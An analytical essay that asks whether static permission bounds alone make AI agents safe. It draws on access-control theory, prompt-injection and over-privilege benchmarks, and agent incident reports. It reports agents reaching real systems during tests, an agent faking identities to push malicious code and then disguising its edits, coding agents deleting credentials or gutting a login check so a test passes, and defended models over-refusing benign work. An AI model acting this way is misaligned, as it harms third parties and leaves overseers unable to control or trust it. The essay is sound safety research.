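# When static permission bounds are, and are not, a complete safety case for AI agents

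## The claim, its terms and a working example

An AI agent is software that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions, usually with a large language model making the choices. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) describes an agent as models and tools running in a loop to achieve a goal. Tools are the ordinary programs through which an agent acts, such as a payment service, a mail server or a file system. A tool call is a request to one of these programs, consisting of the tool's name and the values the agent fills in. The model only produces text, so money moves or a file is deleted only when another program carries out a tool call.

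An agent affects the world only through its tool calls, which makes them an obvious place for a safeguard. Before the agent starts, a person lists the tool calls it may make, and a program outside the agent blocks the rest. Some engineers and vendors base a safety argument on this arrangement. In its simplest form, the argument is that an agent cannot go rogue if a human authorized in advance every action it can take.

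SafeClaw's *What If My AI Agent Goes Rogue?*, which advertises one such product, promises that the agent can execute only what the policy explicitly permits, whatever the agent "decides". Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation for a similar product promises enforcement that stays reliable "regardless of how the agent is implemented". Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, writes that policies at the boundary are "true no matter what the agent does".

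The main attraction of static permission bounds is that nobody has to trust the model. A language model can invent a harmful action, and it can be manipulated by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor and to put the check outside it. A program that compares a refund amount with a limit gives the same answer however badly the model has reasoned. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* goes further and argues that if each copy of an agent can access only what its task needs, it "doesn't matter (very much)" whether agents are capable of scheming.

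Setting limits in advance also has a practical advantage, because it avoids the need to approve commands one at a time. The Understanding AI article describes how its writer tried approving a coding agent's commands individually, often could not tell what a command was for, and ended up giving blanket permission for many of them. The article relies on people reviewing the agent's work before anyone uses it, as well as on access limits. One reader replied that a sandbox holds only against a system not capable enough to break out.

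### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop is the agent's principal, the person or organization that the agent acts for and that grants its permissions. The agent may read any order, refund up to $50 per order to the card used for payment, and email the customer in its own words. The shop has 200,000 refundable orders, and its payment provider won't refund an order twice. The shop approved these permissions once, before launch, and no employee approves individual refunds.

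The working example is close to the ones vendors use. AWS says an uncontrolled retail agent could, among other things, refund more than the limit or look up one customer's data while serving another. Brooker shows a policy that lets a user named "refund-agent" call a refund tool when the amount is below 500.

### Rules with and without a memory

A static permission bound is a rule, fixed before the agent runs, that says which actions the agent may take. A reference monitor, which sits outside the agent, applies the rule by checking every action before it takes effect. In the AWS product, a gateway between the agent and its tools does this and blocks any action that no policy allows.

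Many such rules are memoryless, meaning they apply to each action without regard to earlier actions or the current state of the world. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation among agents, describes classical access control this way, with each request evaluated in isolation against a policy that stays the same for the whole session. Cedar, the rule language in the AWS product, is designed for memoryless rules. It has no loops or stateful operations, and identical requests always get the same decision. One AWS example, which denies refunds more than 90 days after the order date, is still memoryless even though it depends on the current time. The time is supplied as an input to the request, and the rule has no access to the agent's earlier actions.

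Brooker's example of what a box around an agent could guarantee is that a refund can be for no more than the purchase price and each order can have only one refund. The policy printed in the same article only compares one amount with 500, so it checks neither condition. Enforcing one refund per order requires a record of which orders have already been refunded, and that record changes while the agent works.

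A memoryless rule is fully static. A rule that needs a running count or a record of past actions is a runtime control, even if someone wrote it years in advance and never edits it. Runtime controls are safeguards that act while the agent runs and use what has happened so far, such as a daily spending counter or a human watching a dashboard with a stop switch. A reviewer can judge a memoryless rule by reading it. AWS, for example, translates Cedar policies into mathematical formulas and uses software to check for contradictions or for rules that permit everything. For a counter, the reviewer also needs evidence that the count stays correct under load, after a crash and when two requests arrive together.

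The refund agent already depends on both kinds of rule. The limit of $50 per call is memoryless, but the limit of $50 per order depends on earlier calls, since two $50 refunds on the same order would each pass the per-call limit. The per-order limit holds only because the payment provider keeps a record of refunds and rejects the second request.

### What a safety case has to contain

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. In the paper's terms, the claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from those facts to the claim.

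For the refund agent, the claim might be that the agent will not cause the shop or its customers unacceptable harm while handling refund requests. The argument would be that it can take only actions the shop authorized. The evidence would include the policy file, tests of the gateway and the payment provider's terms. The stated setting is this shop with these tools and orders, so the case would not show that the same agent is safe in a bank.

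Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration that the reviewers assessed. Static bounds help with this problem because a limit of $50 per call still applies after the model changes, while evidence about how the old model behaved may no longer apply.

### Two meanings of "rogue"

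In one sense, an agent goes rogue when it acts outside its permissions. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, uses this sense to object to how people describe recent incidents. OpenAI had reported that some of its agents accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, when they could not complete their assigned tasks. OpenAI had not predicted this, but Higgins argues that nothing appears to have restricted the agents from doing it, and that the word "rogue" excuses the company.

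In the other sense, an agent goes rogue when it causes serious harm that its principal did not want, whether or not it had permission for each step. *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (Trent, 2026) uses the word this way, for an agent that does exactly what its instructions or permissions allowed but violates the intent behind them. The security project OWASP also seems closer to this sense. The announcement of its risk list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes rogue agents in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. It puts agents that operate far beyond their intended scope under a separate entry, identity and privilege abuse. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the rogue entry as agents acting maliciously "while appearing legitimate".

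Under the first meaning, the claim is close to true by definition, because an agent cannot act outside its permissions if the monitor checks every action and the rules cannot change. Under the second, it is a substantive claim about harm, which is what a safety case needs. The SafeClaw page establishes the first, that the agent can do only what the policy permits, and within a few lines asserts the second, that an agent gone rogue "hits a wall on every harmful action". That follows only if the policy forbids every harmful action. By contrast, *Faramesh* (2026), which presents a similar enforcement layer, says explicitly that the system does not guarantee a policy that is correct, complete or aligned with any outside objective.

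### The strongest form of the claim

The best theoretical support comes from Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They start from chatbots, where the harm is in the text. A piece of disinformation does the same damage whoever requested it, so a developer can train a model to recognize such text and refuse to produce it. An agent's call to "delete_user(7731)", by contrast, is harmless as text. Whether the deletion is harmful depends on how much authority the action exercises, which Li and Zhao write as auth(a), and on the authority A that the user actually granted. An action is over-privileged when auth(a) is not contained in A. The harm also depends on whether the controlling instruction came from the user or from a document that an attacker planted. Neither the grant nor the origin of the instruction appears in the text the model emits. For example, a shop agent's call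 to refund $50 reads the same whether a lamp arrived broken or the agent was following a forged note in the order history.

From this they build a definition with three coordinates, each of which an action either satisfies or fails:

- Competence (C): the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint (R): auth(a) is contained in A.
- Resistance (B): the action does not obey adversarial control.

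An action that satisfies all three has what Li and Zhao call action alignment. Agent safety scores usually measure only whether the model refused malicious requests and complied with benign ones, and Li and Zhao show that no such score can detect a failure of restraint. For example, if one response to a benign request uses a tool that reaches a single folder and another response to the same request uses a tool that reaches the whole account, both get full marks because both comply.

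They conclude that training cannot make a model act safely, because the model lacks the information that safety depends on. They place enforcement at the boundary, where an external monitor holds the grant, compares each proposed action with it, and permits the action, narrows it or passes it to a human. The check is mechanical, so misleading wording cannot fool it the way it fools a classifier. Since they think the boundary provides the guarantee, they also see reason to remove defenses trained into the model.

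### The evidence Li and Zhao cite

They read three earlier studies, all from overlapping groups of researchers, as signs of the same error. The first, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared ordinary Llama 3 and Mistral models with versions trained to reject injected instructions. When a prompt contained two harmless questions from a general-knowledge test, the ordinary Llama 3 refused the second 4% of the time. After one form of defense training, it refused the second 90% of the time and the first only 6%. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%. The defended models had apparently learned to recognize attacks by their appearance and usual position in a prompt, which are poor indicators of intent.

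Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, then ran defended models as agents on 97 multi-step tasks. Two of the training methods produced models that failed at the first step on 47–77% of tasks, before reading any outside content, against about 3% for the undefended versions. One defended Llama 3 also let through 78% of attacks that used social engineering, against 22% for its undefended base. These effects are large, but the models are small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the damage to competence was not universal. Meta's own defended model completed 85.6% of tasks, against 86.6% for the undefended Llama 3. Its resistance to attacks was still weaker than its own base model's, as it caught 68.0% of them against 79.6%.

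The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models with no added defense training on email, e-commerce and file tasks. Each task offered a narrow option that was sufficient and a broader one. In the first test, the model chose among written skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task, and even the best model failed on 35.5% of requests. In the second test, the model received a skill with its full document and had to choose tools that stayed within that skill. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%.

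Li and Zhao cite two figures from *FORTIS* that need qualification. They say that least-privilege behavior holds end to end for under 15% of requests. That figure is the product of success rates on two separate sets of queries, and it counts choices that were too narrow as failures, along with those that were too broad. For the best model, multiplying the shares that were neither over-privileged nor empty gives about 34%. They also say that models abstain in under 1.5% of cases, but in the tool-selection test GPT-5.4 produced no usable action in 22.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.6%. The benchmark also deliberately makes broad tools attractive by requiring fewer inputs for them, so its rates are not estimates of how often models make over-privileged choices in ordinary use.

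In the second *FORTIS* test, the models were given a skill document that said plainly what the skill could and could not do, and they still overstepped those limits. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model, but weaker evidence for Li and Zhao's explanation that the model never sees the grant.

Two studies by other researchers bear on that explanation more directly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) also found that agents commonly pick over-privileged tools, more so after a tool temporarily fails, and that general safety training does not reliably carry over to this choice. But training agents specifically to prefer the weaker sufficient tool substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful ones while preserving general capabilities. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same benchmark's 544 scenarios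 on eight models and added each tool's privilege to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by as much as 19.3 percentage points, a cut of half, while irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. Training can therefore teach some restraint, and tool descriptions can supply some of the missing information. Li and Zhao's statement that this kind of training is "structurally incapable" looks too strong. Their practical advice holds up better, because even the largest reduction left half of the over-privileged choices in place, and the second study describes visible privilege as a complement to enforcement rather than a substitute.

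### How far this supports the claim

Li and Zhao argue that enforcement outside the model is necessary, but the claim about rogue agents requires it to be sufficient. In their own framework, a permission check addresses restraint but not competence, and it secures resistance only if the monitor also has the source of each instruction. No memoryless rule has that information, because it depends on the current run. Li and Zhao list tracking it through several steps of tool use as an open problem.

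Li and Zhao also list the question of how to specify A. In their account-deletion example, the agent receives an injected request to remove a real user as a demonstration for quality testing. The agent has a working deletion tool, so a rule that allows the tool would let the call through. Li and Zhao count the call as a violation because no one running a demonstration could have granted permission to remove a real user. Their A is therefore closer to the authorized scope (what the principal meant to allow) than to the list of calls the software accepts. For the refund agent, a $50 refund on a $12 mug is within the written limit of $50 per order but almost certainly outside what the shop meant to allow.

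## Check that the bounds cover every action and cannot be widened

A policy file with a $50 limit is not evidence that the reference monitor checks every action or that the rules stay fixed. Both depend on how the shop has built and connected its software.

### What makes a rule binding

The reference monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a US Air Force study of computers shared by people with different security clearances. It checks each program's access to data, devices and other programs. It must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson argued that without the size requirement, there is no way to know that the mechanism works in all cases. Hiring people to attack the system is not enough, because it may still have flaws they didn't find.

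Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many to analyze, so counting it as part of the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements.

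Agents can have the same problem. Suppose the shop adds a tool that runs reporting scripts with the shop's database password. The gateway checks whether the agent may call the tool, but not what the scripts do to the database. By Anderson's reasoning, the scripts are now part of the security mechanism, so a reviewer has to inspect them too.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement to check every access. They extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are wary of saving time by reusing earlier decisions. If the shop lowers its limit from $50 to $20, a gateway that reuses yesterday's approvals may keep allowing $50.

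They also recommend denying access unless a rule permits it, because a mistake in such a rule usually blocks something legitimate and someone soon complains. Mistakes in rules that forbid access usually let something through, which can go unnoticed because people doing their normal work don't try forbidden routes.

### How permitted steps can widen authority

A monitor that checks every action is of little use if some permitted actions change the rules it enforces. Suppose the refund agent may save case notes in a shared folder, and an engineer later moves the gateway's policy file there. The agent can now raise the limit from $50 to $5,000 and send a $5,000 refund, and the monitor will approve both actions. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file. One must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has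 access, whether O'Hara can change who can change it, and so on.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) turned this into a mathematical question. It represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the user's or program's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a short list of operations, such as adding a right or creating a new row. For example, a typical command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

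A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can make that right leak. Many leaks are harmless because owners share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted users from the table before checking whether it is safe.

They proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system of this kind. The proof uses commands to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's tape, the rights record the tape's symbols and the machine's current state, and each command carries out one move. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

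Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected two errors in the original paper's other results, but the main theorem stands. They proved that it is also undecidable whether a particular user can ever gain a particular right to a particular object, which is the question a reviewer is most likely to ask.

Restricting the commands can make safety decidable:

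- If no command can create users or objects, the table has a fixed size and an algorithm can settle the question. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the table.
- If each command performs only one operation, safety is also decidable. But this rules out something as basic as creating a file and recording its owner in the same command.
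- Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 for which the time needed grows only in proportion to its size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.
- If no command can add a right, nothing can leak, and reading the table is enough.

A shop should aim for the last of these with its agent. It can keep the policy file where only named engineers can edit it, and give the agent no tool that creates accounts, access keys or new permissions. The general theorem is then no obstacle. Harrison and colleagues stressed that it does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

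### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse authority when no permission has changed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

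According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, unforgeable tokens that identify an object and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not have supplied one for that file.

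The refund agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to read any order, but a customer should see only their own. If a customer asks about a stranger's order number and the agent replies with the details, every call the agent made was still within its permissions.

A memoryless rule can prevent this by allowing the agent to read an order only if it belongs to the customer it is serving. But the gateway must take the customer's identity from the login session, because if the agent fills it in, a persuasive email may be enough to get around the rule.

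### Why the check belongs outside the agent

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, prove that no general procedure can verify in advance that an arbitrary agent will never attempt a forbidden action. They assume that a perfect verifier exists and construct an agent as a counterexample. The agent ignores all outside instructions, simulates a Turing machine, and tries to delete the root directory if the machine halts. To classify this agent correctly, the verifier would have to determine whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

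The theorem doesn't show that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents, though Shi and colleagues take it as evidence of this. It is about what an agent will try to do, which a reference monitor doesn't need to predict to respond correctly. If the constructed agent asks to delete the root directory, the monitor checks the action against its list and refuses. If the simulated machine never halts, the agent never makes the request, and the monitor has nothing to refuse.

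The theorem is therefore a reason to put enforcement outside the agent. A reviewer has no general method for certifying the agent but may well be able to certify a small program that checks its requests. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, and an agent with no tools is trivially safe. But nobody has a practical way to prove this for an agent run by a large language model.

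Shi and colleagues have a better argument against relying on static permissions alone. An agent can read email to summarize meeting notes or to find password-reset links. A rule that permits only reading email allows both, so the agent can cause harm while staying within its bounds.

### Delegation to other agents

Agents can also pass work to other agents. The refund agent might ask an accounts agent to record each refund in the shop's books. The accounts agent can change entries that the refund agent cannot, so it could become a confused deputy.

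In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo (2026) proposes that every privilege used along such a chain must have been part of the original grant. A request starts with a set of privileges C₀, and the set available at step i is Cᵢ. Each step must come with evidence that the previous step caused it, and its privileges must satisfy Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. Privileges can therefore be dropped but never added, so those at the last step are all in C₀. The accounts agent could change other entries while handling a refund only if the original grant included that power. Ordinary access tokens don't ensure this, because a program that holds several tokens can use any of them for any request.

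The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. Gallo assumes that attackers cannot forge the evidence linking the steps or compromise the program that checks it, and leaves how to construct that evidence to separate work. Systems that name their operations differently also need a translation at each handover, and a translation that is too permissive grants extra authority without breaking the model's rules.

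The guarantee also depends on how narrow the original grant is. A request that starts with authority over one customer's order cannot read another customer's order, but a nightly job that the shop starts with authority over all 200,000 orders can read any of them, because every order is in C₀.

*Bounded Agents* narrows authority each time one agent delegates to another. An agent's scope lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, and the combinations of actions it may not perform. When an agent delegates, software outside the model keeps only the permissions that both its scope and the new agent's role allow, and carries over every prohibition. The software also passes on a budget that limits, for example, irreversible effects and computing cost.

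The paper proves that the resources an agent can reach within this budget never increase from one agent to the next. The proof requires each new agent to inherit the record of what earlier agents have used, so the guarantee depends on a runtime control and not a purely static bound. The proof also covers only one chain of agents at a time. If the refund agent starts ten sub-agents in parallel, a reviewer needs to check separately that they share one budget.

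*Bounded Agents* states that its method does not judge whether an authorized action is the right one. The method also relies on other software for detailed checks of the values in each tool call, so the shop would still need a separate rule for its $50 limit.

The paper's tests insert the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the results do not depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the controls reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to 0% in all four domains. Requiring actions to match a task declared in advance reduced the success rate of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%, so about one in eight still succeeded. The controls also lowered the agents' performance on their tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

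### A bound that was assumed and absent

A bound can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of Claude models in environments built by an outside partner. The environments were connected to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor its partner knew, and the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. In three incidents, models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

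Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving the same partner and another environment wrongly connected to the internet. It also faulted the models' behavior, but it believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A safety case for these tests could have claimed that the models would not harm outside systems because they could not reach them. The reasoning would have been sound, but the isolation did not exist. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not disconnect it, and an open connection causes no errors that would alert anyone. Anthropic's later search for affected runs covered about 141,000 transcripts but at first missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident.

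Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment should allow no outside connection except to the model itself, and the access keys for that connection should stay outside the environment. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. Neither is a bound, but an instruction doesn't give the model a false belief about where it is.

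### What a reviewer should ask to see

For the refund agent, a reviewer should ask for:

- A list of every route by which the agent can affect anything, including network connections and stored passwords. A recent test should show that a refund request sent directly from the agent's machine to the payment provider fails.
- Test results showing what the gateway does during start-up, after a crash and during maintenance. It should refuse any call that it cannot check, and it should apply a lowered limit immediately.
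- The names of the people and programs that can change the policy file, the gateway or the login system, and of those that can change this list. Neither the agent nor any program that acts on its requests should be among them.
- The rules and code that make up the check, with evidence that someone has analyzed all of it. Automated analysis of the rules does not cover the tools behind the gateway.
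- The source of the customer's identity for each type of call.
- If the agent can delegate, the permissions that each sub-agent receives and a test of several sub-agents drawing on the same budget at once.
- The date of the last check of the running system, since a design document shows only what the engineers intended.

A shop that buys its gateway from a vendor may not be able to get all of this. Its safety case should then list whatever is missing as an assumption and name someone responsible for checking it.

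## Check what the human approved

Even if the monitor checks every action and nobody can change the rules, a safety case that relies on human authorization still has to show what the human authorized. The shop's one approval, "refund up to $50 per order", covers 200,000 orders, and the agent can choose any of 5,000 whole-cent amounts for each order worth $50 or more. The approval therefore allows up to a billion different refunds, and nobody at the shop has looked at any of them.

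### Kinds of action and particular actions

The shop approved a kind of action, but each action the agent performs is for a particular customer, on a particular date and for a particular reason. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) divides an action into six parts: the operation, its object, its content, the actor, the tool and the time. Its example is the request "notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking someone to approve it.

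A permission usually fixes some of these parts and leaves the rest to the agent. The shop's rule fixes the operation and the tool and caps the amount, but it doesn't specify which orders deserve a refund. The manager who approved it was presumably thinking of lost parcels and broken lamps, but those reasons are not in the policy file. If a customer asks when a parcel will arrive and the agent sends $30 as a goodwill gesture, the call still passes the gateway's checks.

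The evidence in the previous section, about monitors and policy files, can show that the software permits a refund like this one, but not that the manager meant to allow it.

### How often agents leave their authorized scope

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things that their permissions allow but their user did not authorize. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For each, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions were out of scope. They then varied these cases to build AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and software development.

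In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user has not authorized it to post from their account. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix.

The test environment was designed so that the agent could always finish the task without overstepping, but no access control blocked the out-of-scope action. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs its loop), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

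Agents left their authorized scope in 19.2% of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was 19.1% among runs in which agents completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed in scope. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to the one they were working on (23.5%), than under malicious instructions planted in the environment (17.6%).

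Zhang and colleagues read too much into their figure when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorized. Every task in the benchmark is based on a case in which an agent overstepped, and every task contains some pressure to overstep again, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. The benchmark might also miss failures, because runs lasted about five minutes at most and the judge counted only the out-of-scope actions listed in advance.

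Agents could also contact a simulated user. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they did so before finishing the task, against 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but it is still a correlation:

- Nobody assigned agents at random to ask. Some feature of a task may make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.
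- Many of the questions came too late to help. Of the 313 overstepping runs that contained a question, 214 had all their questions after the first overstep.
- The simulated user refused every out-of-scope request, because Zhang and colleagues had instructed it to. A real user might say yes.

### Overeager coding agents

Coding agents need broad permissions because almost any programming task involves editing and deleting files. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with those permissions when the user makes a harmless request. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, some project notes and an old backup holding the only copy of the company's live passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. In another, the user asked the agent to make a failing test pass. The agent rewrote the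 login code to let everyone through, leaving a comment in place of the check.

The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. Qu and colleagues did about 7,500 runs on four agent products and six models, all older than the ones in AuthorizationBench. A run counted as overeager if it set off at least one trap, such as deleting the password backup. When two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs, they disagreed with 6 of the 25 that the software flagged, so the rates may be somewhat too high.

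Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what the user consents to. They took 76 scenarios and ran each with and without a consent statement, using Claude Code and three models:

| Model | Overeager with consent statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

These effects are large, but they shrank in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied four other features, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files. In the full set, explicit limits lowered the rate by only 2.6 points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 points for MiniMax-M2.7, which could easily be chance. Results from the 76 hand-picked scenarios were also unstable, and the 21.1% figure for MiniMax-M2.7 came out at 6.6% with a different random seed. Qu and colleagues treat the results from this smaller set as an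 upper bound.

A consent statement is worth writing, but a safety case can't rely on it. In one run, the agent deleted a file marked "do not delete", even though the prompt had also stated what was out of scope.

The largest differences were between products. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as a framework that asks before continuing, had overeager rates of 0.2–4.5%. The other three products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

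Qu and colleagues report in an appendix that they switched off interactive confirmation for the tests, including in OpenHands. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking a human prevents overreach, though they credit OpenHands's gating. Something about OpenHands does seem to make agents more restrained, perhaps its built-in instructions or the way it runs a task.

### Internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

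In Anthropic's incidents, described in the previous section, everyone assumed there was isolation when there was none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem in July 2026. Its sandbox held, and its agents had the access AISI intended.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

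The most serious actions came from an agent that tried to get an open-source project on GitHub to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's systems.

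AISI gives several reasons for caution:

- It had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so these were not the models that the public can use.
- In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Other runs had the necessary instructions, and the agent still overstepped in some of them.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.
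- It is unclear how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional test.

The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would do something similar, but it is a good reason not to assume that a human who authorized access also authorized the actions that relied on it. AISI staff approved internet access for a purpose, and the rule did not limit access to that purpose.

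AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring for each test as it runs. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) also examined the models' failure to respect limits as a contributing cause. It says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it does not treat better alignment as a substitute for containment. Li and Zhao would also put the guarantee at the boundary, but AISI gives more weight to the model's restraint than they do.

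### Approving every action

The shop could try to close the gap by having an employee approve each refund, so that a human nominally authorizes each specific action. How much this helps depends on how carefully people read the requests. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, whose agents may ask for permission many times a day.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

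*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

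Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It analyzed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, so a person who approves a single command may in effect be approving a whole kind of action.

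In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. A second had a model review the actions. The third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

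The standing rules are the closest of the three to a static permission bound, and they did worst. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. The main cause was people's later approvals rather than firm rules. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later, and they often said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, a person approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

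Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people in the third group approved more. It does show that real users often approve out-of-scope requests, unlike the simulated user in AuthorizationBench. It also suggests that many people would rather not settle their permissions in advance when invited to.

An employee who approves refunds all day would probably develop similar habits. Individual approval may still be worthwhile for large or unusual refunds, which are few enough for someone to read. For the rest, the shop depends on its one approval before launch, so the wording of the rule matters a great deal.

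### Could better rules have prevented this?

A defender of static bounds can reply that all of these bounds were badly drawn. AISI needed downloads but granted open internet access. The tidying agent needed to delete temporary files but also had permission to delete passwords. On this view, the rules should be narrower, and the evidence includes no case of a well-written rule failing.

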